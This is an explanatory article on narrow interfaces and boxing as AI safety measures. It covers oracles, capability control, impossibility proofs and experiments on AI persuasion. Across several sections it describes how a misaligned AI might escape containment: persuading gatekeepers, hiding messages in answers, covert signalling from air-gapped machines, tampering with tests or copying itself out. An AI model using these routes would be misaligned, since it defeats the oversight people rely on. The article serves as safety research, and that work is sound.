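# Narrow interfaces between people and AI systems as a safety measure

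## What is a narrow interface between people and an AI system?

A narrow interface is a deliberately limited set of channels between people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A channel is any path by which information or effects pass between the system and the world, such as a chat window, an internet connection or a robot arm. A person who reads an answer and acts on it is also a channel, and the hardest one to control. AI safety researchers study narrow interfaces because such limits might let people get useful work out of a system that nobody fully trusts.

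A language model with an open interface might talk to anyone, on any subject and at any length, in text or a synthetic voice, and remember last month's conversation. Behind a narrow interface, the same model might take typed questions from one trained operator and return only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The model can work out just as much as before, but much less of it can reach anybody. The open version might talk a user into running a harmful program, while the restricted version would have to do so using only those three answers.

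The three permitted answers come from *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford. He concluded only that a system limited to those answers would need considerably longer to manipulate its questioner, not that it could never do so.

One reason people want such limits is that an AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users do not want. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe misalignment by its effects, as outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes nobody intended. Their everyday example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they like to hear, which can strengthen a vulnerable person's dangerous belief. This can happen without malice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point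 out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it may take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. An interface can limit both the permitted actions and the users.

The other property is capability. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. Much of the early work on restricted interfaces assumes a superintelligence, because a limit that works on an ordinary chatbot may fail against a system that can outthink the people guarding it.

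### Oracles and boxes

This literature often uses two older terms, oracle and genie. An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contrasts it with a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. By these definitions, a pocket calculator is a narrow superintelligent oracle, because it is better at arithmetic than any person. Calculators don't worry anyone, so the concern is about oracles that can answer questions on any subject, including people.

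Boxing means isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels. Armstrong described a physical box, which might be a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) surrounded by high explosives and covered by a concrete bunker, with a gatekeeper willing to set off the explosives. The system inside would have no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts. He preferred simple precautions to sophisticated ones, reasoning that a very capable AI might defeat an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

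How narrow an interface is depends on how much gets through it and to whom. The term overlaps with "oracle" and with physical isolation, but it means something different. An oracle that writes long essays for millions of readers has a wide interface, even if its computer is physically isolated. A warehouse program that can issue only four fixed commands has a narrow interface, but it isn't an oracle, because it moves boxes instead of answering questions.

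### Limiting, shaping and checking

Armstrong sorts other ways to make an AI safer into three broad groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, by locking it up or restricting the information that goes in and out. Motivational control shapes what the system aims at. Developers might write explicit rules, train the system on human feedback, or specify a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes for it to maximise. Checks and balances come afterwards and are meant to catch bad behaviour early. For instance, the operators might wait until the oracle has given its answers, then pick some at random and verify those exhaustively.

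A narrow interface is a form of capability control. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, writes that boxing makes a system safe by "restricting its interface rather than its internals". This is attractive because people can inspect a wall or a list of permitted commands, while the aims of a large trained model are hard to determine by examining the model. Moon and Varshney (2026) base their approach in *Containment Verification* on this difference: safety training and monitoring of a model's reasoning both depend on properties of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify, whereas the software around the model is ordinary code that can be formally verified.

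A limit on the interface does not change the system's aims, which is also its weakness, because safety then depends entirely on the limit holding. Armstrong thought researchers "probably already have a good idea" of how to do capability control and that the larger gains lay in motivation. That seems right for physical confinement but too confident for conversation, because people have only recently measured what limits on a conversation achieve.

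### What there is to narrow

Designers can adjust at least seven aspects of an interface, and it can be narrow in some and wide in others.

| Dimension | A wide setting | A narrow setting |
|---|---|---|
| Set of answers | Any answer at all | "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" |
| Form | Free prose | A proof that a program can check, or a command with fixed fields |
| Medium | Live voice and video | Plain text |
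| Speed and amount | Instant replies of any length | Short replies at human typing speed |
| Relationship and memory | Years of contact, all of it remembered | One short session, then a wiped memory |
| People admitted | Anyone with an internet connection | One trained operator |
| What the AI is told | The web and the user's files | The question and the data it requires |

These settings trade off against one another. If the oracle may also state a probability to three significant figures, it chooses among hundreds of answers instead of three, which leaves more room for a hidden message. But Armstrong notes that the operator may then need fewer follow-up questions, and each follow-up is another chance for the oracle to pass something on. The sensible measure is the total information that gets through over the whole series of questions, and the safety of designs with very short answer lists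 depends on that total.

Another kind of narrow interface restricts the form of an AI system's requests. Moon and Varshney consider agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They allow agents only typed actions, or requests made by filling in a fixed form. A payment form might have fields only for a payee and an amount. The surrounding software can then refuse any amount above a set limit, however good the model's reasons sound, because it doesn't process those reasons. Such a form doesn't help anyone decide whether a paragraph of advice is true.

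Text is the usual first choice of medium, and Armstrong's oracle communicates only in text. A cautious developer could let testers begin with text and add images, sound and video later. But an AI system can still be very persuasive through text alone, and the speed and amount of text matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert human persuaders who had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win bonuses of £1,000. After further coaching, the experts could tie with an AI, but only one that had to reply at human speed with messages of human length. Both versions of the AI used text, so restricting the medium gave little protection by itself.

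Time is the dimension of narrowness that people most easily overlook. Oberman models an oracle that earns reward for the user's approval in each round and can choose messages that deepen the user's reliance on it. In his worked example, the oracle's best policy includes building reliance when a session lasts sixteen rounds, but not when it lasts fifteen. The threshold would be different elsewhere, but the example shows that two deployments with identical channels can give the same system opposite incentives. Armstrong had recommended a related limit, resetting the oracle after each run, because this prevents it from forming some long-term plans.

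Who is allowed to talk to an AI system matters more as AI systems become more persuasive. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers the extreme case of a model that could reliably convince most people of any viewpoint in a single conversation. Any contact with it would be dangerous by default, and a company using it internally would need extreme measures to compartmentalize information. Even a trained operator can be persuaded, but the model would gain less by persuading one who cannot change the company's code or anyone's access rights.

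Armstrong ranks limits on what the AI is told last among these information controls. Every question reveals something about the person asking it, and people can't measure how much a superintelligence would infer. He makes one exception, for operators who put the same question to several oracles and compare the replies. It then helps if the oracles know nothing about each other, since they would have to come up with the same lie independently.

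### From the sealed box to the public chatbot

The idea predates the terms now used for it. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines of greater than human intelligence so that people could study and use their outputs safely. By 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tested the scheme's weak point, the human gatekeeper, in role-playing games. He played the confined AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would earn $10 if they kept him in. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts. Five games with a human playing the AI prove very little about machines, but they do show that gatekeepers can't always be relied on to refuse.

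*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, published in *Minds and Machines*, is the first systematic treatment that most later authors cite. It defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and went through the available methods of control one by one. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) covered a more practical matter, testing a new system with human-level or greater intelligence. The tests might be unsafe, since some goals would give the system a reason to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or win over its developers.

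Some researchers still advocate boxing a finished superintelligence. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes keeping many of them in separate boxes. It leaves the engineering of the boxes to others and concedes that more boxes mean a greater risk of at least one escape. Bengio and colleagues observe that earlier oracle research tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train the AI inside the box instead, so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. Training would never reward the system for the consequences of its predictions. The safety of this oracle would depend mostly on motivational control, with checks on its answers before release.

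Outside a few settings where rules demand tight limits, interfaces have become wider. The strongest models now talk with the public and act as agents with tools, which puts them closer to Bostrom's genies than to his oracles. AI browsers give systems more access to data and more influence over what users do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and agents can buy products or deal with third parties on their own. Proposing a narrow interface today therefore usually means proposing to remove channels that people already use and like, which early writers seldom had to consider.

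### Three answers to the safety question

Oberman disputes the common-sense argument that a narrow interface is enough for safety. According to that argument, an AI that can only talk changes the world only when a person acts on what it says, and that person is always free to ignore it. Oberman objects that this freedom applies to a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a relationship, during which people may come to follow more and more of the advice. A narrower claim is easier to defend. Moon and Varshney prove that software can block every forbidden action of the types it handles, whether or not the model is misaligned, provided that the model has no other route to the outside. That may be enough for unauthorised network traffic or destructive file operations, but the proof doesn't cover deception.

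Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the second answer, that a restricted AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong reasoned that a system with access to a factory would have countless physical ways to escape, and that removing them is an achievement even if the system could still persuade people to let it out. A box also gives people a place to apply other precautions.

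The third answer is that narrow interfaces fail where the stakes are highest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that an uncontrolled superintelligence would end human life and could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the possibility that such a capable system would try to alter its containment instead of staying within it. It also describes a problem that exists even with an honest oracle, whose advice can change the outcome it predicts. If an oracle announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail.

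Those who give the second and third answers mostly agree, as Armstrong himself does, that a misaligned superintelligence writing free prose to a human reader would be extremely dangerous. They disagree about how much follows from this. The text-terminal argument is much weaker if the systems are less capable or the channel is too narrow for prose, and someone has to work out how narrow is narrow enough. The sceptics' worry also applies before superintelligence, since the AI systems in Hackenburg's study were already more persuasive than the experts hired to oppose them.

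## Why would fewer channels reduce risk, and does the argument hold for a superintelligence?

The simplest argument for a narrow interface is that it can block harmful plans without people having to know the AI's goals or foresee the plans. Every harmful plan needs some way to affect the world, and removing that way stops every plan that depends on it. An AI without an internet connection can't copy itself to a server abroad, whether its goal is to survive, to make money or to please a user who asked for the copy.

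A large advantage of closing a channel is that the defender doesn't have to think of each plan that would use it. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard may notice so many ways to steal the painting that he can't block them all, even though he could have thought of any one of them himself. Bricking up the only door would block most of them at once, but visitors could no longer see the painting.

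The argument fails if people mistakenly think they have removed a channel. Security researchers have made a computer without a radio transmitter send signals at mobile-phone frequencies by controlling how it accessed its memory. They needed a hacked phone nearby to receive the signals. Keeping phones out of the room would have prevented this, but the people guarding the computer would have had to know that such an attack was possible.

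The argument also doesn't cover plans that use the channels people keep. Armstrong expected a superintelligence to have many such plans. It could promise its gatekeepers a world without poverty or disease, exploit rivalries among them, or give them brilliant technology with a hidden flaw that served its own ends. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off, whatever it did. He therefore denied that boxing alone could make a superintelligence safe, although he was arguing for boxing at the time.

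### Can intelligence make up for missing inputs and outputs?

Narrow channels can limit even a superintelligence, because being clever doesn't help much without the means to act. People who doubt boxing often say that a superintelligence would find a way around any restriction. But a mediocre player will beat a chess engine far stronger than any human if the engine may use only half of its pieces. The engine still calculates further ahead, though the winning lines need moves that it can't make. An AI that wants to harm somebody and may only send them 500 words is in a similar position, and could do much more harm if it could also walk and fire a gun.

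Fewer channels also give an AI less information about its reader. It has to know something about a particular reader to choose the words most likely to influence them. It can infer a great deal from a few questions, as Armstrong warned, but a stranger's typed request for a bridge calculation doesn't reveal everything about the stranger.

The chess example shows that a large enough handicap can defeat a large advantage in skill. It doesn't show how large the handicap has to be, and an engine that starts one pawn down will still beat almost anybody. Chess also has fixed rules that both players know, but nobody has a full list of what can be tried in a conversation, so a confined AI might find tactics that its guards have never seen. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen, and an AI with only a text channel could similarly gain much more power by persuading an operator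 to connect it to the internet.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the AI can still send. A system that returns one number between 0 and 1 has very little ability to influence people, whereas one that writes essays can use language to get people to act for it, as most human leaders have done, even though it has no body.

### Is a safe oracle easier to specify?

Armstrong also preferred oracles because people would find it easier to say what a safe one should do. If libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, because it would act on them, and the other groups would object. Armstrong said that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi matters for a safe autonomous AI but not for a safe oracle. All the groups could accept the same description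 of a safe oracle, as an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately.

Armstrong estimated the size of this advantage using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A description of everything that one group values would be far longer than a description of an oracle's job, so by this measure a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to specify than an oracle. He advised against taking the comparison too literally, and he was right, since nobody has written either description. He also thought that the hardest part of writing rules for an oracle would be to define space and time so that the AI understands them as people do, which is necessary even for a rule like "stay in the box".

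The instruction to "answer accurately" also doesn't always determine which answer an oracle should give. If a bank fails because an oracle predicted its failure, the prediction was accurate. But if the oracle had called the bank sound, depositors might have stayed calm and the bank might have survived. Either answer would have been accurate, so the choice between them has to rest on something else, and people with different values would choose differently.

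The groups might also agree on what a safe oracle is and still fear each other's oracles. An oracle that answers Hitler's questions accurately is safe only in the sense that it has no plans of its own. Armstrong acknowledged that owners could use oracles for selfish or destructive ends. His argument remains useful because it means developers don't have to write down a complete morality before they build anything. But after writing a short description of the oracle's job, they would still have to produce a system that follows it.

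### The case for restricting systems near human level

The argument looks different for weaker systems. In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. Besides shaping the AI's motivations, developers can change which options it has, which he calls option control. A narrow interface is one way to do this.

Carlsmith traces the traditional scepticism about boxing to what he calls superhuman strategies, which are routes to power that people couldn't have thought of beforehand or couldn't recognise while the AI was following them. Bostrom's view of a confined superintelligence was that "sooner or later, it will out." But this worry is about an AI much cleverer than its guards. A system near human level has no superhuman strategies in this sense if people can recognise every harmful plan it is able to carry out. Doubts about boxing a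 superintelligence are a poor reason to neglect work on such systems, which Carlsmith considers one of humanity's most promising ways forward.

The guards would still have to look at the right moment, and a narrow interface makes that easier. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI needs five harmful actions to copy itself out of a company's computers, and reviewers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. If the AI could send so few messages that the same reviewers had time to check half of them, the chance would fall to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This assumes that the reviewers pick messages at random and recognize harmful ones.

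Limiting a channel's speed also gives people time to respond. An AI that needs a thousand harmful actions to escape would probably be caught by a spot check, but it might finish them all before anyone responded to the alarm. It couldn't do that through a channel limited to ten requests an hour.

Carlsmith would use these restricted systems for safety research, so that people are better prepared for stronger ones. He wants reliance on restrictions to be temporary. Even a system that is roughly human-level overall will probably be superhuman at some things, so it might come up with a few plans that people can't recognise. For a full superintelligence, he thinks the people guarding it would need superhuman help from other AI systems that they could trust. He is very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on restricting a superintelligence without such help. Restrictions might still do some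 good even then, because an AI that rates its chances of escape as poor has less reason to try.

### Is talking a narrow task?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think many proposals for restricted AI combine two incompatible requirements. They argue this in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Years ago, senior people in AI suggested to them that a very persuasive AI could convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only have to talk, so it wouldn't need robots or a biology laboratory.

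Yudkowsky and Soares reply that talking is not a narrow task. Politicians would be wary of an AI that was famous for changing people's minds. To persuade them anyway, it would have to predict how people would react to many different remarks and then steer them towards an unlikely result. An AI that can do this can plan in general, and its developers can't confine that ability to conversation. They compare this to training an AI to drive red cars and finding that it also drives blue ones.

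This is a good reason not to assume an AI is harmless just because its job sounds harmless. It is a weaker argument against narrow interfaces, which don't assume that the AI lacks other abilities, only that nobody gives it the means to use them. The persuasive AI is dangerous because its developers have left open the channel it is best at using.

They could close that channel too by having the AI output only mathematical proofs, which a trusted program would check so that people hardly had to look at them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system would be too limited to help. They ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building an AI that gets hold of a biology laboratory, and report that nobody has given them a good answer. The AI couldn't prove that it is safe to use, because that is not a mathematical statement. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people picture a tightly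 restricted AI when discussing the dangers and an almost unrestricted one when discussing the benefits.

Their standard is very high, though, because an AI can be well worth having even if it does nothing to stop other people from building a dangerous one. The objection is much more serious for Carlsmith's plan, which depends on restricted systems doing a great deal of valuable research. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that any AI able to do alignment research would already have to be aligned. Carlsmith believes that AI systems within some range of ability could do much of this work and still be unable to overpower the people guarding them. Who is right depends on which abilities AI systems acquire first, so a better interface can't settle the disagreement.

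### How persuasive could an AI become?

If people keep reading what an AI writes, how much a narrow interface reduces risk depends heavily on whether the AI is capable of superpersuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or actions far more effectively than the most persuasive humans can. People who argue about whether superpersuasion is possible often have different abilities in mind, so the table lists them separately. The last column gives what the AI would plausibly need for each ability, because an interface can withhold it.

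| Level | What the AI could do by talking | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Convince people of well-supported points, but persuade less well than a friend or a good salesperson | A reader |
| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as the best salesperson at a local car dealership | A reader who is open to the idea |
| Charismatic leader | Win people over to goals they would never have chosen, as a few historical figures did | Trust, and usually time |
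| Tailored mass persuasion | Do this to very many people at once, with a different approach to each | Access to those people and facts about them |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands | Deep knowledge of how minds respond |
| Complete control | Make a person do anything that the body is capable of | A detailed model of that person's brain, and a way to steer it |

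AI systems have already beaten expert human persuaders in text debates, so there is little doubt that AI can reach the lower levels. It is harder to judge whether AI could reach the level of a charismatic leader. Some humans have, and an AI that gave excellent advice or ran a company better than any person could might earn the same devotion. But famous persuaders owed a lot to circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian tsar and tsarina largely because they believed he could heal their son, and other people at court noticed his influence and murdered him. Personality cults also relied on posters everywhere, which a confined AI doesn't have.

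If an AI can persuade one person with tailored messages, it seems able to persuade many people this way, because it can run many copies of itself. Religious texts and manifestos have persuaded millions of people without tailoring. But advertisers and political campaigns already tailor messages to groups, and going from a hundred versions of a message to one for each person may add little. Operators can also prevent mass persuasion by letting only a few people talk to the AI.

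The argument for the hypnotic level is that people sometimes act wildly out of character, and a superintelligence might find patterns behind this in more data than any psychologist could read. Human hypnosis is some evidence against this. It works only on suggestible people in the right setting, doesn't make them harm themselves or others, and may partly be playing along.

The case that an AI could completely control a person is the weakest. Some brain state precedes each thing a person does, so in principle some series of words or sounds might bring that state about. Researchers can find inputs that make an artificial neural network give a chosen output, but they do it most easily when they have the network's internal numbers, which nobody has for a human brain. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats with light, but they first had to make the neurons sensitive to it and shine the light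 directly on the brain. A seizure is also much cruder than walking across a room and typing a password. The brain may be too chaotic to predict for more than a moment, or take too much computation to simulate, and a text channel may carry too little information in either direction.

A misaligned AI may not need any of the upper levels. If one operator can connect it to the internet with a single command, a car salesperson's persuasive skill might be enough when the operator is having a bad day. If the same step requires three people who never speak to the AI, even an AI with hypnotic persuasive power could fail. The gatekeepers who gave in during Yudkowsky's role-playing games knew they were writing to a human, and real prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. But a gatekeeper who is certain that nothing can persuade him may conclude that he can safely keep talking for as long as he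 likes, and a patient AI would benefit from that belief.

### The proof that containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument is based on the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program that uses the algorithm to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and looping if it is "stops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

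Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that there is an algorithm, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out some action that harms people.
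3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful action.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with T and I as its input. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

The impossibility proof extends from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one operation that harms people. It also uses a strict definition of containment, under which a control strategy must stop the AI from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and must let it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to decide whether any given program will harm people. No algorithm can do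 this for every program, so no single algorithm can contain a superintelligence in every case.

### Why one restricted system can still stay within limits

The impossibility theorem rules out a check that works for every program, but particular programs can still be checked. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge explained this in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem can be proved. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers work on particular programs and can write them to be easier to check. CSER adds that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Its complexity might still make its behaviour very hard to predict in practice,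 but that difficulty wouldn't come from the impossibility theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, supports this. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size, but people can still settle particular sizes. In 2021, there were still about 40 machines with five internal states that nobody could classify. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The difficulty grows without limit as the machines get larger, so Alfonseca and colleagues don't expect anyone to manage the same for a superintelligence.

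They also anticipated the suggestion that people should build only programs simple enough to verify. They reply that such programs can schedule trains, but a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to be general. This is a reasonable objection to restricting the AI itself. A narrow interface instead restricts communication between the AI and people, so the AI can be as general as its developers like.

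Their strict definition of containment requires a container that blocks everything harmful and nothing harmless. A narrow interface instead blocks nearly everything, including a huge number of harmless answers, so it doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI will do.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version. A judge function checks each output of the model. If the judge accepts the output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a fixed answer that the judge is known to accept. In the paper's example, an image classifier is supposed to report the probability that a picture shows a cat. Nothing in its training prevents it from returning 1.3, so a last step forces every result into the range from 0 to 1, and we can know this will work without understanding the classifier.

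The filter also avoids the limit set by a more general theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not rule out a guarantee that programs behind the filter produce only approved outputs, because the filter makes this true of all of them.

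The guarantee holds only if the model finishes, because otherwise the judge never receives an output to check. A language model that writes one reply is easy to cut off after a fixed number of steps. But an agent calls the model again and again, and Melo and colleagues point out that approving each reply separately proves nothing about the whole loop. They propose adding a counter that forces the loop to end. Any property of the system can then be checked in principle, but often not in practice, since even a model that accepts only 20 characters of text, at 8 bits each, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or more than 10⁴⁸. The later version of their paper has a confident title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but they had noted in the preprint that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned.

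Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks this escape works only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, because only then can a safety certificate last. He agrees that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system, although this may take impossibly long. But for systems that rewrite their own code, he applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe after the next rewrite, and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe afterwards.

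That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify the AI once and then let it improve itself. It matters much less if the proof, like Moon and Varshney's, is about a gate that the AI can't rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita lists boxing and rigid monitors among the ways to contain such a system, but says that each makes the system less general or less useful.

All these guarantees are only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge for payments is easy to write, but it is far harder to write one that decides whether a page of advice will lead its reader to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine. Such a person can carry out any program by following written instructions, so a judge that had to predict the effects of every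 possible text on them would face the same impossible task as Harm.

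## How much does limiting an AI's messages reduce its power to persuade?

In the most direct test so far, limiting AI systems to short, slow messages made them about 30% less effective at changing people's political opinions. The restricted systems were still as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues included this test in a series of four experiments. Most of the researchers were at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations, some with AI systems and some with other people.

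### How persuasive is an AI without limits?

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a partner who argued for the policy, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is how many more points the other participants' ratings moved than the control group's.

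The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Hackenburg and colleagues told them to persuade by giving information, because that strategy had worked best in earlier research. The table shows how five groups of human persuaders did on the same task.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
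| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

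The debaters had several advantages. They chose the policies by vote, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's effect. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and reviewed what it would have written in their place in past conversations. Even so, the best of the 275 individual humans in the first two experiments moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups.

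### What changed when the messages got shorter and slower

Apart from how well it chose its words, the AI had the advantage of writing more and replying faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a restricted AI, with a target of 51 words per reply and an average delay of 92 seconds. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the team adjusted the limit every day, and replies averaged 55 words. Conversations with the restricted AI had as many exchanges as those with the unrestricted one.

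The unrestricted AI moved opinion by about 13.8 points, 4.1 more than the coached debaters' 9.7. Restricting the AI reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, which brought it level with the debaters. Given the statistical uncertainty in the 4.2 points, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

Limiting the AI's messages reduced its word count much more than its persuasiveness. With about six and a half exchanges per conversation, the AI's total fell from roughly 1,900 words to roughly 350, a cut of more than 80%, so persuasion per word was nearly four times as high. This suggests that a modest word limit won't make an AI harmless, because the first few sentences of a reply seem to produce most of the persuasion. Designers would probably have to limit replies to far less than the length of an ordinary human message to remove most of the effect.

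Making an AI no more persuasive than a very skilled human is still useful, because institutions such as banks and prisons already have rules for dealing with persuasive people, such as requiring a second signature. But the limit wouldn't protect an operator whom a skilled human could persuade.

### Does the amount of information explain the difference?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came largely from how much information it delivered. They used an automated system to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The restriction cut these from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and each doubling of the claims added about the same number of points. After they controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI no longer made a significant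 difference.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was restricted, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only six or seven points, and the AI seemed more human to them than the unrestricted version did.

But nobody varied the number of claims by itself. The restricted AI was both briefer and slower, so a designer can't tell from the experiment which limit to keep. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies could leave people less time to think of objections, so the delay may matter on its own.

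The coached debaters are also evidence against the idea that persuasion depends entirely on information. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Evidently people can persuade well with few facts, and an AI might learn to do the same if its developers trained it to write briefly. Hackenburg and colleagues only gave their models instructions, which told them to use an information-heavy strategy, the kind that a word limit hurts most. An AI that could pick its own strategy might lose less than 30% of its persuasive power.

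A word limit also cuts good arguments along with bad ones. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so readers weren't filtering out the false ones themselves.

### Taking away the conversation, and then the reasons

A stricter interface would allow the AI one message and no replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study led by Hackenburg and published in 2025, compared a single message with a conversation. Some British adults talked with an AI, and others read a 200-word message that the AI had written. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, so the single message had about 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect.

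Removing the conversation seems to reduce persuasion more on some subjects than on others. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either chatted with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of fixed cards, and both the model and the cards argued for one side. The chat's persuasive advantage over the cards was largest when people were choosing investments and smaller on public policy.

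The AI did worst on health, where people chose between two invented food supplements. When it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards were presented as reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually convincing. Participants also found the AI repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

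On the evidence of the policy studies, filtering manipulative language, such as appeals to fear or guilt, out of a conversation wouldn't make an AI much less persuasive, though it might make the conversation more decent. An AI instructed to manipulate used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies, while a version with the same goal but orders not to deceive used them in 8.8%. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

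None of these experiments limited the AI to "yes" or "no". The closest test is an older one by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They showed 1,192 people news headlines or trivia statements and asked them to rate how true each one seemed from 1 to 5. An AI system then gave its verdict, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

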